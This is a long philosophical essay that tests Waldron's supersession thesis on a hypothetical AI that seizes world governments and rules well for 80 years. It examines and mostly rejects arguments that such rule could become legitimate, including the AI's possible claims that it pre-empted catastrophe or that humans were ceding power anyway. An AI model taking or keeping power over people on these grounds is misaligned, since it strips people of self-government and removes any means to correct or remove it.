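# Would the Wrong of an AI Takeover Fade with Time? Jeremy Waldron's Supersession Thesis and Its Critics

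## What a wrongful AI takeover is and whom it wrongs

In an AI takeover, artificial intelligence systems seize power from human beings. Most writing on the subject is about how likely a takeover is or how to prevent it. But suppose an AI took power without anyone's permission, ruled well, and went on ruling until almost everyone alive had grown up under it. Would its rule still be unjust? The legal and political philosopher Jeremy Waldron has defended a relevant claim, known as the supersession thesis, that a situation that was unjust at the start can stop being unjust because relevant circumstances have changed. Waldron had in mind land that European settlers took from indigenous peoples, and Waldron's critics mostly write about land and colonial rule too. Nobody appears to have published work applying the thesis to rule by an AI, so the applications that follow are inferences from texts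 on these other subjects.

### Takeover and disempowerment

The philosopher Adam Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, reserves the word "takeover" for cases where AI systems actively seize power and thereby disempower humanity. This definition excludes cases where a group of people uses AI to seize power for themselves, and cases where AI makes the world too complicated for humans to steer.

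Even with the definition fixed, "AI gains power" doesn't by itself imply "humans lose power", because "power" can mean two things. Power-to is the capacity to do a broad range of things, and one party can gain it without making others worse off. A researcher who cures cancer gets rich while everyone else gets healthier. Power-over is the ability to get others to do what they otherwise would not. A good basketball coach has it over a team that consents to the training, and this doesn't harm the team. But when someone holds power over others illegitimately, those people have by definition lost something. Bales therefore asks about three separate losses. Domination is subjection to illegitimate power. Incapacitation is the loss of the capacity to build a decent life, with food, shelter, friends and some meaning in it. Disenfranchisement is humanity's loss of influence over the decisions that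 shape civilisation.

A takeover by a competent and kindly AI would not generally incapacitate people if living standards rose, and many could do more with their lives than before. It would still disenfranchise them more or less totally. Whether it would dominate them is harder to judge, since Bales stays mostly neutral on what makes power illegitimate and also assumes an AI with no concern for human flourishing, which makes the verdict easier to reach. On one view that Bales considers, power over people is domination unless the holder uses it for their benefit, and a kindly AI might pass that test. It would fail the test of Philip Pettit, the main modern theorist of republican freedom, who holds that a person is free only if nobody has the capacity to interfere with them arbitrarily, whether or not anyone uses it. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost 2026) applies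 this view to AI and concludes that even a perfectly benevolent superintelligent governor dominates its citizens if they have no effective way to contest what it does.

Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, doubts that domination of that sort is so bad. Luck is answering Robert Sparrow, who used Pettit's account to argue that a friendly superintelligence would leave humans in the position of a kind owner's pets. Luck applies the same argument to God. God could also interfere in human choices without being subject to human control, and humans could not remove God from power, so anyone who accepts Sparrow's premises ought to hope that God does not exist. People who would welcome a God will therefore want to reject one of the premises.

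This seems a fair objection to the idea that a superior no one can remove is bad merely by existing. It does much less to excuse a takeover, because the God in Luck's comparison took nothing from anyone, whereas a takeover happens to people who were already governing themselves, well or badly.

### Where the wrong lies

An AI takeover takes away each person's share in governing. The share is small (one vote among millions, the right to stand for office, the right to help throw a government out), but only the person who holds it has the right to give it up. So a takeover can wrong people even if it never hurts them. The closest human parallel is a well-run country that annexes its neighbour without violence and gives every new resident full civil rights and a vote. Many people think the annexed population still has a complaint, because nobody asked them. The AI's subjects have the same complaint,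 and they can also object that they get no vote afterwards.

Rule by unelected experts is not always wrongful. Democracies hand large powers to central banks, constitutional courts and regulators. Rost points out that such delegation works because a legislature or an electorate can watch the body, judge its performance and take the power back. An AI that seized power was never delegated it, and its subjects cannot take it back. The lack of authorization makes the seizure wrong when it happens, while the subjects' inability to take power back continues in every year after it.

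The takeover most clearly wrongs adults who had a working vote and lost it, and almost as clearly wrongs children who would have grown into one. People who lived under a dictator are a harder case, because the AI took from them a share of control they did not have in practice. Bales remarks that a cruel dictator's loss of control differs from the loss of democratic control. That is surely right about the dictator, who had no right to that control and so can hardly complain of losing it. But the dictator's subjects can still complain, because they had a claim to govern themselves, which the dictator denied before the takeover and the AI denies now. Whether people born later have a complaint of their own depends on questions about inheritance and the regime they live under, which need separate treatment.

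### Losing influence without a seizure

Humans could end up with just as little influence without a takeover. Matthew Barnett, who argues for giving AI systems legal freedoms, calls one such outcome peaceful human disempowerment. Humanity's share of wealth, prestige and decision-making falls, perhaps to a very low level, but there is no great violence, and the AIs neither steal human wealth nor subvert the legal and political order to strip people of their rights. Barnett compares this to what happened to the landed aristocracy during the Industrial Revolution. As a class, it went from running society to having a minor role, but many aristocrats stayed rich or got richer because most of the new wealth was not taken from them. He argues on moral grounds that since we let human children grow up, acquire legal freedoms and become powerful, it would be arbitrary to refuse the same to an AI with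 the right kind of mind merely because it is not biological.

The contrast does not depend on that argument. A landowner whose influence shrank because other people built factories had a right to fair treatment while it shrank but no right to the old share of influence, whereas someone whose vote an AI cancelled had a right to that vote.

The contrast is less clear in practice. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe much the same drift and expect it to end in catastrophe. As AI replaces human labour and judgement, they argue, it weakens explicit controls such as voting and consumer choice. It also reduces economies' and states' dependence on human participation, a less visible control that has kept them roughly in line with human interests. Wealth is then used to influence politics and culture, which makes further replacement easier. None of this requires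 AIs to coordinate in seeking power, and the loss of human influence could be effectively irreversible. If they are right, a process in which every step was lawful could leave people with votes that no longer decide anything. That would be a disaster, and possibly an injustice, but it would be hard to say when it happened or who did it. Waldron's thesis starts from an identifiable wrong, so a seizure is the case to test it on.

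A deliberate handover falls between drift and seizure, and the idea was publicly disputed in November 2026. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for Axios that some employees of the AI developer Anthropic had come to think humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. They reason that once AI can demonstrably cure diseases or prevent disasters better than any person, keeping humans in control becomes irrational or even unethical. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, objected that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI", and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wanted people to have "the agency over the future".

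Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied within hours that it was absurd to say he wanted to surrender human free will. Castro (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, published in Newsweek, that Amodei wanted AI to stay subject to "legitimate democratic processes" and thought the Axios report had blurred the distinction between an AI governing society and an AI completing a task such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* that he also accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". Axios stood by its story.

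Nobody in this exchange defended a seizure of power, but the argument for handing power to AI rests on how well it would govern. Amodei answered that society should never trade legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency or security. The same disagreement would arise if an AI took power without consent and then governed brilliantly. People may also mistake expecting AI to take control for consenting to it, but expecting something does not authorize it. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) covers an October lecture by Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, who thinks much of the industry already accepts that AI will take increasing control of governments and companies. Ball says they accept this because it seems inevitable to them, not because they agree it is good.

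### The example: years 0, 40 and 80

This report uses one invented case throughout. In year 0 an AI takes control of the world's governments without authorization from any electorate, parliament or court. Some people die, though far fewer than in an ordinary war. Each death is a grave wrong in itself, but the number is kept low here so that the deaths do not obscure the loss of self-government. The AI then governs well, and living standards keep rising. Nobody can remove it, by vote or by force.

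This report considers the same regime again in year 40 and year 80. By year 40, everyone under forty has known no other government, and anyone who was old enough to vote at eighteen when the AI took over is at least fifty-eight. By year 80, the youngest former voter is ninety-eight. The example assumes ordinary lifespans. If the AI cured ageing, its victims would still be alive, and much of the puzzle about later generations would look different.

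In a variant of the basic example, a company built the AI and launched it so that it would take power. The AI, not the company, rules afterwards, and the company's staff are its subjects like everyone else. This changes who can owe anything. In the basic example, the AI is the only candidate for wrongdoer, and a sceptic may doubt that a machine can do wrong, as opposed to doing damage. In the variant, some people planned the takeover. They share responsibility with the AI (if it can bear any), and so does their firm, which may still have money and records in year 80, when the planners are dead.

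### Three questions, and what repair involves

Whether the seizure was wrong, whether the present situation is unjust, and what is owed now are separate questions, but it is easy to mistake an answer to one for an answer to the others.

If the seizure was wrong in year 0, good government in year 40 does not change that. Whether the situation is unjust depends on people's relations to their ruler and to each other at the time of asking, so the answer in year 80 could differ from the answer in year 1. Waldron's thesis concerns this second question. What is owed now depends on the answers to both questions, and on what is possible, who is left to make amends, and who is left to receive them. Someone could consistently hold that the seizure was wrong, that the AI's rule in year 80 is no longer unjust, and that the AI still owes the survivors an honest account of what it did. Someone else could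 hold that the rule is as unjust as ever, but that a sudden return of power would kill millions, so something less is owed for now.

Bales comes near the second question in a footnote about a mixed civilisation of humans and AIs in which the AIs exert most of the control. Bales suggests that once such a society existed, the disenfranchisement of humanity might be just if the AIs had moral status and had more influence because there were more of them. That would not mean that people still deciding whether to create such AIs should want this outcome. As in Waldron's thesis, the verdict depends on when one asks. But Bales's reason is that a larger group may fairly have more influence in a shared society, and this does not justify rule by a single AI that seized power and cannot be voted out.

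"Repair" here covers four things that might be owed after a takeover: restitution, compensation, acknowledgment, and guarantees against repetition. Restitution is giving back the thing taken, in this case the power to govern. Compensation makes up for a wrong or a loss with something else, such as money. Acknowledgment is a public and truthful statement of who did what to whom, with or without an apology. These need separate names because they may not lapse together. *Supersession, Reparations, and Restitution*, an article on Waldron, argues that changed circumstances can end a claim to restitution while a claim to reparation survives.

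Justice here concerns whether people have the rights, resources and treatment due to them, while legitimacy concerns whether a ruler has the right to rule them. A usurper who provides excellent courts and hospitals might do well on justice and still lack legitimacy. In the interview *Territoriality, Sovereignty and Secession*, the political theorist Anna Stilz says that a state's right to rule depends on both protecting basic rights and representing its subjects' shared political will. The AI in the example could meet the first condition by year 5, but nothing in the example would make it meet the second. Justice and legitimacy overlap if a say in government is among the things due to people, since illegitimate rule is then one kind of injustice. Still, showing that the AI's subjects have their fair share of everything else would not be enough to show that the AI has the right to govern them.

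## Waldron's argument that changed circumstances can end an injustice

Waldron set out the supersession thesis in his 1992 essay "Superseding Historic Injustice". The law professor Gordon Christie quotes its central sentence in *The supersession of Indigenous understandings of justice and morals*. In it, Waldron suggests that a change of circumstances can turn an act that began as an injustice into a just situation, "so far as its ongoing effect is concerned". The act itself remains as wrong as it ever was. Waldron (2004) repeated the argument at greater length in *Settlement, Return, and the Supersession Thesis*, using invented cases about water.

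### The waterholes

Waldron imagines several groups living on a large plain, each with its own waterhole, where everyone knows there are enough to go round. One group, the Gs, may use their waterhole without asking anybody and may turn away the Fs, who have a good one of their own. Then an ecological disaster dries up every waterhole in the east of the plain except the one the Gs use. Waldron thinks the Gs can no longer turn the Fs away. They might even have to draw up a rationing scheme for everyone in the east, and so no longer be free to drink as casually as before. The Gs got their waterhole fairly and have done nothing wrong since, but the disaster has changed what they may do with it.

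Waldron then adds an injustice to the story. While water is still plentiful, the Fs, purely out of greed, force the Gs to share their waterhole and refuse to share their own. The Fs are already drinking at the Gs' waterhole when the same drought comes and leaves them with no other. Waldron concludes that their use of it has stopped being an injustice and has become part of what justice requires.

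The invasion adds nothing to the Fs' claim. If they had stayed at home until the drought, they would have had the same right to drink, because any thirsty neighbour has that right. But it is only a right to share the water. If the Fs had driven the Gs away, the drought would not have made that just, since the Gs need water too.

*Supersession, Reparations, and Restitution* moves the story to a small planet with three bundles of resources, and adds a detail about cost. One bundle lets one group flourish, but it will keep two groups alive only at subsistence level. After the disaster the intruders cannot hand anything back without risking their lives, and the original owners are much poorer than they used to be through no fault of their own. So supersession can be expensive for the victims. (Waldron has a further version in which the invasion itself is what strands the Fs, which raises problems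 of its own.)

### The general form

Waldron calls the situation just after the wrong S1 and the later situation S2. In S1, in 1860 say, an indigenous people lacks resources to which it has a right. One can set out the argument like this:

1. A wrongful act produces S1, in which some people lack a thing to which they are entitled.
2. Whether someone may justly hold a thing and keep others from it depends partly on circumstances, such as how much of it there is and who needs it.
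3. Circumstances of that sort change while the people are still without the thing.
4. In the new circumstances, the principles that condemned S1 no longer entitle those people or their descendants to have the thing back.
5. So the later situation, S2, is not unjust, although the act that led to it was.

Premise 2 is a general claim about justice, and premise 3 is a factual claim. Premise 4 depends on both facts and moral judgement, and people who agree about everything else can still disagree about it. Waldron's point is that applying the same principles to different situations can lead to different conclusions. The principles normally stay the same, so he is not claiming that people had one morality in 1860 and have another now.

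The thesis is only that all five statements can be true together. Waldron warned in 1992, as Christie also reports, that supersession does not always happen and that whether it does depends on which circumstances matter morally and how they have changed. Replying to critics thirty years later, he added that supersession comes in degrees, although whether any has occurred in a given case is a yes-or-no question.

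Waldron distinguishes this from a change of remedy. If the Fs' drinking were still unjust after the drought, but stopping them would cause a war, one would look for a second-best way of putting things right. Waldron makes the stronger claim that the Fs' drinking is no longer unjust after the drought, so it needs no remedy. Whether the Gs deserve compensation for the original invasion is a separate question.

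He also adds, in brackets, that the descendants of the victims may still lack things they are entitled to in S2, but that one can explain and correct any such injustice without mentioning the original wrong. Suppose that people are entitled to a say in their government simply because they live under it. Then an AI ruler that refuses its subjects a say in year 80 wrongs them. Supersession would not answer their complaint, because it does not depend on the AI's seizure of power in year 0.

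### Why Waldron thinks nobody can deny it

Waldron argues that if circumstances affect what counts as a just acquisition, they must also affect what counts as an unjust intrusion. He concludes that a change in circumstances can affect whether *continuing* to hold something is still unjust. To deny this, he says, one would have to treat historical entitlement as "utterly impervious" to the circumstances in which people acquire things and withhold them from others.

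The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick seems the obvious person to deny that changed circumstances can end an injustice. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he defended a historical theory of entitlement, on which people are entitled to what they hold if they acquired it fairly when nobody owned it, or got it by a fair transfer from someone who was entitled to it. If theft or fraud breaks this chain, a principle of rectification applies. Entitlement does not depend on whether the resulting distribution matches what people need or deserve. The theory might seem to imply that a theft in 1860 taints every later title to the same land.

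But Nozick does allow changed circumstances to limit property rights. He accepts a version of the Lockean proviso, named after John Locke, which forbids people to acquire or use property in ways that leave others worse off than a certain baseline. Like Waldron, he uses the example of a water hole. Nobody may take the only water hole in a desert and charge whatever he likes for the water, and someone who already owns a water hole may not charge whatever he likes if all the others happen to dry up. Nozick says every title carries the "historical shadow" of the proviso. So the best-known defender of historical entitlement already agrees that a drought can limit what a blameless owner may do.

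But he doesn't agree that the owner loses ownership, and this seems to be the weak point in Waldron's argument. Someone can accept that the thirsty Fs may drink and still insist that the waterhole belongs to the Gs.

A. John Simmons develops a position of this kind in *Historical Rights and Fair Shares* (2012, first published in 1995). He offers a limited defence of historical theories of property, and replies to Waldron that historical rights can adjust to new conditions without vanishing. Fifteen years before Waldron's essay, David Lyons had discussed a case in which castaways divide an island among themselves and a second group then washes up with nothing. In *New Indian Claims and Rights to Land* (1977, reprinted in 1981), Lyons suggested that the first castaways might have to give up private ownership altogether, if pooling everything would serve all the islanders better. He also doubted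 that Native Americans have special claims today because their distant ancestors were the first occupants. Simmons thinks that the first castaways typically have to downsize instead, giving up enough for the newcomers to have a fair share. What remains is still theirs, and nobody may pool it without their agreement.

In *Why indigenous land rights have not been superseded*, Reibold (2019) reaches a related result by splitting ownership into separate rights, such as the rights to use land, control it and benefit from it. Present occupants keep the rights they need, and the remaining rights go back to the indigenous owners. In the waterhole story, the Fs need to drink, but they don't need to sell the water or decide who else may have some.

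These replies accept premise 2 but dispute how far premise 4 reaches. Waldron's general argument does not settle that, since it shows only that a change in circumstances *can* alter a claim. He is inclined to go further because of what he calls the spirit of the thesis, which is that people who find themselves "unavoidably side by side" (a phrase he takes from Kant) must share what is around them as though they were a new community, even if some of them are there because of an injustice. One can accept the thesis and still give the past more weight than that.

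Waldron distinguishes Nozick's principle of rectification, which deals with wrongs that may be over, from supersession, which answers the claim that an injustice is still going on. A follower of Nozick could therefore agree that the Fs now drink justly and still hold that they owe compensation for the invasion.

### What time does, and what must happen at once

On Waldron's argument, the passage of time alone would not make AI rule just, whether it lasted forty years or eighty. He knows of no argument, even in the law on long possession, that relies on time alone. Such arguments rely on things that usually come with time, such as settled expectations or the loss of good evidence about who owned what. (He concedes that adverse possession, which can eventually make a squatter the owner, comes close to being an exception.) The change on the plain takes a single dry year, while in New Zealand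 it took generations because the main change was in who lived there. Lambrecht (2025), in *Supersession-Proof Reparations*, says that the thesis applies most plausibly to the distant past, since circumstances seem to need a lot of time to change in the relevant way. That is reasonable for land, but an AI in charge of every government could change circumstances quickly.

Waldron says that changed circumstances may also intensify the original injustice. If the Gs' waterhole had started to shrink while the Fs' stayed full, the Fs' intrusion would have become worse. An AI's success might have the same effect. If the people of year 40 are healthier, better educated and more peaceful than those of year 0, they are also better able to govern themselves, and any excuse the AI had for keeping power from them is weaker.

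Waldron is strictest about wrongs that are recent or still under way. He argues that nobody should commit an unjust act, and that others should stop anyone who tries. If the act has already produced an unjust situation, people should do everything possible to reverse it immediately. The possibility that the situation might become just if left alone is, he writes, "not even the scintilla of a reason" for leaving it alone. If anything, it is a reason to hurry, because victims who can see supersession coming may suffer additional despair.

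Waldron wrote this about Israeli settlements in the territories that Israel occupied in 1967. He considered it undeniable that establishing them was unjust, and held that unjust settlements should be dismantled. But he thought that if they were not dismantled and circumstances changed enough, justice might one day require maintaining them. In 2004 he did not think the changes that mattered in New Zealand had taken place in the occupied territories. The settlers still had somewhere else to go, because all the settlements were within a day's walk of a state to which they had a right to return.

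In year 1, then, the prospect that people will be contented in year 80 gives the AI no reason to stay in power and nobody else a reason to let it stay. Since nobody can remove the AI, the duty to reverse the seizure falls mainly on the AI itself, which could hand power back. In the variant where a company launched the AI, the company's staff share the duty if they still have any means of carrying it out.

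### New Zealand

Waldron developed the argument for New Zealand, where his family settled four generations ago and where he is still a citizen. He says he is sure this background has affected his views.

In the Treaty of Waitangi of 1840, Māori chiefs ceded sovereignty to the British Crown in return for assurances about their property, their authority and their way of life. The Crown then bought most of the South Island from the tribe that lived there, Ngāi Tahu. It paid just over £14,750 for about 34 million acres, more than half the land in the country, or about a tenth of an old penny per acre. Ngāi Tahu had 35,000 acres left. The Waitangi Tribunal, which the government set up in 1975 to investigate such grievances, found that the British had acted unconscionably and had repeatedly breached the treaty. Waldron accepts that this was an injustice.

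He then lists what has changed. The population, now Māori, European and very often mixed, is about twenty times what it was in 1840. Most New Zealanders, including most Māori, live in cities. European farming, mining and fishing methods have transformed what the land and sea produce. It might once have been reasonable to expect the settlers to go home, as the settlers of some failed colonies did, but millions of their descendants now have nowhere to go. Given these changes, Waldron says, it "boggles belief" that justice could require anything like what it required when Europeans first arrived.

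That is hard to dispute, but justice could require something quite different from what it required in 1840 and still require the return of a good deal of land. Some of the changes also have opposite effects on scarcity. A larger population makes land scarcer, as the drought did with water, whereas better farming eases scarcity, as rain would, because each acre feeds more people. People's current uses of the land also differ in urgency. The Fs would die without the Gs' water. New Zealanders could not do without their homes, but few of them would go hungry if Ngāi Tahu got back some of the great sheep farms, whose leases, Waldron says, the Tribunal's findings called into question.

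Patton similarly argues in *Historic Injustice and the Possibility of Supersession* that Waldron establishes only that unjustly produced distributions of property may become just in certain limited circumstances, and that it isn't clear that colonisation in Australia meets the conditions. Waldron thinks descendants can properly demand apologies and acknowledgement, and perhaps at least symbolic compensation. But he opposes reversion, the proposal that land and powers of government should return to their original holders because those holders have been entitled to them all along.

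### What would have happened otherwise

Waldron has another doubt about redress for old wrongs, which is easy to confuse with supersession. *The Problem Stated* explains that Nozick's principle of rectification requires a wrongdoer to leave the victim no worse off than if the injustice had never occurred. Applying the principle requires knowing what would have happened instead. According to Sanderson's *Against Supersession* (2011), Waldron objects that nobody can verify this. A tribe that kept its land in 1850 might have sold some of it for a fair price in 1880, or lost it in a war with its neighbours. Each possibility leads to a different present, and some depend on choices that nobody ever had the chance to make.

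The two doubts are independent. Someone could be certain that the Gs would still have had their waterhole to themselves without the invasion, and yet think the Fs are allowed to drink there after the drought. Someone else could reject supersession and still not know how much compensation to pay.

Sanderson, a legal scholar and a member of the Opaskwayak Cree Nation, answers the doubt by arguing that we need to work out only where the injured party would be today if the wrong had not happened, not where everyone would be. The injured party is the Indigenous group, which keeps its identity as its members are born and die. Because the group held its land in common, there is no need to trace what each descendant would have owned. One can often be fairly confident about the group itself. Sanderson thinks it very likely that Indigenous peoples would never have sold their lands, because the idea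 of selling land was inconceivable to them and is practically untranslatable into their languages. The argument does not require certainty about this. Sanderson also cites work on probabilistic causation in tort law, the law of civil wrongs, where courts routinely have to decide what would have happened using imperfect evidence.

This works well for land but less well for an AI takeover, because a thief might be able to say with certainty that the stolen thing would have been destroyed if he had not taken it. Sanderson replies that this question does not arise for Indigenous land, since land is not typically destroyed, and non-Indigenous people were responsible for all the land ruined by uses like strip mining. Self-government is more fragile than land. A nuclear war, a dictator or another AI could have ended it. The AI in the running example might say that it took over just before one of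 these would have ended self-government, or that people were on the way to handing over their power anyway.

It would have to prove either claim, and it would probably control most of the evidence. Even with proof, it would have shown only that the seizure left people no worse off, not that they agreed to it. Lambrecht distinguishes claims to redress that depend on an injury, usually measured against what would otherwise have happened, from claims that depend only on having been wronged. People who lost their vote in year 0 can make the second kind of claim however well things turned out.

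### What the running example would need

For Waldron's argument to get started in the case of the AI, three things have to be true.

1. Something relevant must have changed since year 0, other than the date. A good deal has. Living standards have risen, almost the whole population is new by year 80, and hospitals and food supplies may have come to depend on the AI.

2. The change must matter to some principle of justice, and the same principle must have condemned the seizure in year 0. The drought matters because there is a principle about sharing water among thirsty people, and while every group had plenty, that principle gave the Fs no excuse for invading. It is harder to find a principle that does the same work for the AI. Suppose someone says that the AI's rule has become just because whoever governs best is entitled to govern. If the AI was already the best governor in year 0, that principle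 would have permitted the seizure, and there would be no injustice to supersede.

3. Someone must have a present need that restitution would defeat. Suppose that in year 30 a new disease breaks out, which the AI did nothing to cause, and that only a treatment programme run by the AI keeps a billion people alive. If returning power would end the programme, the need is as serious as thirst. But if the AI could run the programme under an elected government, the disease would justify it in treating people and not in ruling them. There is also an odd difference from the waterholes. The Fs had taken the water and it was the Fs who needed it, whereas here the people in need are the ones who lost their power to the AI. If their need is the reason for not giving it back, one would expect the AI to ask them.

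## Whether the argument extends from land to the right to rule

Waldron's argument about land and water depends on scarcity. Government is not scarce in that way, since one group can govern itself without depriving its neighbors of what they need to survive. For an AI's seizure of power to stop being unjust on Waldron's grounds, some change other than scarcity would have to remove the injustice, as the drought does on the plain.

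Waldron argued in a 2006 lecture, published in 2013 as *Supersession and Sovereignty*, that the job of governing has changed. People expect a modern state to do many things that no government did in 1840, so a ruler who could have done the whole job then may be unable to do it now. This differs a little from his argument about land, because ideas about what government is for change along with the circumstances, and it matters whose ideas they are. He could restore the parallel by saying that the principle stays the same (whoever governs must be able to do what government has to do) and that the growth of the job is the changed circumstance.

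### Two ways of giving government back

Waldron distinguishes two things people might mean by returning sovereignty. Regime reversion restores the government that the usurper ousted. Popular-sovereignty reversion restores a people's right to choose its government, whatever form it chooses.

Kuwait is a case of regime reversion. Iraq invaded in August 1990 and declared the country an Iraqi province. Early the next year an American-led coalition drove the Iraqi army out, and the emir returned to power. He had dissolved parliament in 1986, so the restored government gave Kuwaitis little say.

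The Baltic case is closer to popular-sovereignty reversion. The Soviet Union annexed Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania in 1940, when all three had authoritarian presidents. When the countries recovered their independence in 1991, those presidents were long dead, and nobody proposed installing new authoritarian rulers. Estonians, Latvians and Lithuanians regained the right to decide how to be governed, and they held elections.

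Hong Kong is harder to classify. Britain took Hong Kong Island from the Qing empire in 1842 and handed the whole colony to the People's Republic of China in 1997. The Qing dynasty had fallen in 1912, so the handover wasn't regime reversion. It was popular-sovereignty reversion only if the relevant people were the Chinese as a whole, because Hong Kong's inhabitants had no vote on it.

In the running example, regime reversion in year 80 would mean reinstating roughly two hundred governments, some of them dictatorships, nearly all of whose members are dead. Few people would probably want that. Popular-sovereignty reversion is the more serious proposal, but it raises the Hong Kong problem on a larger scale. The AI took power from many separate peoples and has since governed them as one. Someone would have to decide whether the right to choose a government should go to each of those peoples, such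 as Peru's and Denmark's, to humanity as a whole, or to units that did not exist in year 0. That is a reason to consider the form of the handover carefully, and perhaps to let people vote on it, but it hardly shows that there is nobody to hand power to.

### The fire brigade

Waldron argues against regime reversion on the ground that the ousted regime may no longer be able to do what a government must now do. He compares a government to a fire brigade. To extend the comparison, suppose a town of wooden cottages has a volunteer brigade with buckets and a hand pump. Outsiders wrongfully push the volunteers aside and take over. Sixty years later the town has tower blocks and a chemical works, and the outsiders' successors have long ladders, foam and years of training. The volunteers' grandchildren, who still have only the buckets and pump, ask for the job back. They are right that the outsiders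 wronged their grandparents. But a fire brigade exists to put out fires, and the people in the tower blocks have an excellent reason to refuse, because the grandchildren are not equipped to fight fires there.

The argument works well against regime reversion. By year 80 the AI may be running power grids across continents and designing vaccines within days, and a cabinet and civil service like those of year 0 could not simply take over. But the fire-brigade argument concerns who is fit to do the work, and does not settle who should be in charge of the people doing it. A town can keep the trained crew and their ladders and still elect the council that hires and dismisses them. Rost cites the political philosopher David Estlund, who calls confusing the two questions the "expert/boss fallacy", because knowing better than other people does not by itself give anyone the right to rule them.

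Other prominent philosophers share Waldron's view that the authority of government comes from the need for it and not from consent. Kant argued that people who cannot avoid living side by side must submit to a common law, whether they like it or not, because without a shared judge each person's rights depend on everyone else's opinion. John Rawls held that everyone has a natural duty to support just institutions that exist and apply to them, even if they never promised to. The natural-law theorist John Finnis argues that a community needs someone to settle how its members will act together, and that a ruler's authority rests largely on being able to do so effectively.

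None of the three fully supports the AI's claim to rule. Kant comes closest, since he says that once a revolution has succeeded, its unlawful beginning does not release people from the duty to obey the new order. On that view, people would have to obey the AI long before year 80. But Kant also thinks that a deposed monarch keeps a right to the throne if the uprising was unjust, and that rulers must gradually move their states towards a republican constitution. So, for Kant, subjects may have to obey a usurper who is obliged to reform the state.

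Rawls's duty applies only to just institutions, and his principles of justice include equal political liberty. In his later work on international justice, he uses the term "benevolent absolutism" for a regime that respects human rights but gives its members no meaningful part in political decisions, and he does not count such a regime as well ordered. Finnis's argument favours whoever can coordinate people now, which in year 80 is the AI, but it would equally favour an elected successor once people began to follow its laws.

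### Why competence would not have been enough in year 0

A principle that the best governor may rule would have permitted the seizure too. Empires have defended themselves with this principle, and Waldron rejects it. He denies that his argument would have justified imposing colonial rule merely because the colonisers' government could do far more than the one it displaced. Critics reply that he needs to explain how a difference in capability can count against returning power if it could not justify taking it.

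His best answer is probably to treat competence as a threshold. A government must be able to do what its people need, and once it can, a more capable rival has no right to replace it. The governments of year 0 mostly met that threshold, so the AI had no right to oust them. By year 80 the job has grown and only the AI can do it, but he can still consistently condemn the seizure.

It also costs Waldron something. In a country whose state had collapsed by year 0, nobody passed the threshold, and the argument would have let the AI take over there. Some people would accept that for a limited time, as they accept temporary international administration of a country after a war. And in year 80 the answer depends on what people could do with help. If the AI could teach them, or go on running the grids under an elected government, then an elected government would pass too. (If the AI made the job too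 hard for people in the first place, it has a further problem.)

Someone could instead argue that overthrowing a working government is dangerous whoever runs it, so the AI was wrong to do it in year 0 and people would be wrong to do it in year 80. But the danger of sudden change is a reason to change slowly, and a twenty-year handover might avoid most of it. And if disruption is the only obstacle, Waldron would have to call this a change of remedy rather than supersession, because the AI's rule would still be unjust in year 80 and people would only be looking for a safe way to end it.

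### Newcomers, human and artificial

Waldron argues against popular-sovereignty reversion for a different reason, which is that restoring a people's right to govern may now mean giving it power over others who have arrived since. Māori governed themselves in 1840, but today they are a minority in New Zealand, and a Māori government of the whole country would rule over millions of people who had no part in it. Waldron would rather define "the people" as everyone in the territory than as one ethnic group.

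The Baltic states show that the worry is real. By 1989 ethnic Latvians made up barely half of Latvia's population, because so many people had moved there from elsewhere in the Soviet Union. After independence, Latvia and Estonia recognised the citizens of 1940 and their descendants as citizens, while hundreds of thousands of other residents had to apply for citizenship. Those residents had a good case for a vote, but not for continued rule from Moscow. So even when newcomers have strong claims, those claims support a wider electorate and give the usurper no right to rule.

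After an AI takeover, the problem hardly arises. The people governed in year 80 are those who lost power in year 0 and their descendants. Many will have moved between countries, but they can vote where they live. Restoring self-rule to all of them would put nobody under the rule of outsiders. On this point, the case against reversion is much weaker after an AI takeover than in the colonial states Waldron had in mind.

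It would be stronger if the newcomers were AI systems. Suppose that by year 80 there are a billion of them besides the ruler, that they can suffer and make plans, and that they have lived and worked among people for decades. A government chosen by humans alone could delete them or put them to work as it pleased. If having to live side by side is what matters, it is hard to see why they should be excluded from choosing the government. Humans might have to share self-government without giving it up, just as Simmons's castaways had to make room for later arrivals without losing everything they had.

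It is hard to say how large the AI systems' share should be. One vote each works for human beings partly because nobody can quickly create more of them. A ruler that could copy AI systems at will could create a majority, and it would be strange if that entitled it to stay in power. Legal protection without equal votes, or a fixed share of seats, might be fairer, though either would need to be justified to the AI systems themselves.

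Governing does not show that an AI has interests anyone must weigh. In *Automatic Authorities*, the political philosopher Seth Lazar (2024) gives a rough test for when a system exercises power itself and is not merely a tool. It must be able to affect someone substantially, be able to do otherwise, and not be under another agent's effective control. A system could pass this test without being conscious or a moral agent. If the AI does have interests that must be weighed, they give it a claim to decent treatment and perhaps to a share in decisions, like any other member of the population.

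### Territory and the people who hold it

Theories of territory are relevant because they try to explain what gives anyone the right to govern a place. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy divides territorial rights into jurisdiction, control of borders, and control of natural resources. The political philosopher Cara Nine stresses the difference between jurisdiction over resources and ownership of them. That difference limits what we can infer about government from the waterhole example, since thirst can give the Fs a right to drink the Gs' water without giving them a right to make the Gs' laws.

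The encyclopedia also sets out rival accounts of where territorial rights come from. Statist theories base them on what the state does, either keeping the peace (the Hobbesian version) or meeting standards of justice and legitimacy (the Kantian version). On non-statist theories, the state only exercises rights that belong to a cultural or political group. The AI would satisfy the Hobbesian version almost at once. It would have much more trouble justifying its rule if the rights belong to the group, because it would be holding in trust something its subjects own, and they never appointed it trustee. The fire-brigade argument is persuasive mainly to people who already lean towards a statist view.

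Nine's theory supports the group's claim to rule itself. Roughly, a collective can hold territorial rights if it can govern itself with at least minimal justice. The humans of year 0 could do that in most places, and the better-educated humans of year 80 presumably could too. A ruler outside the collective does not acquire the collective's rights by governing it well.

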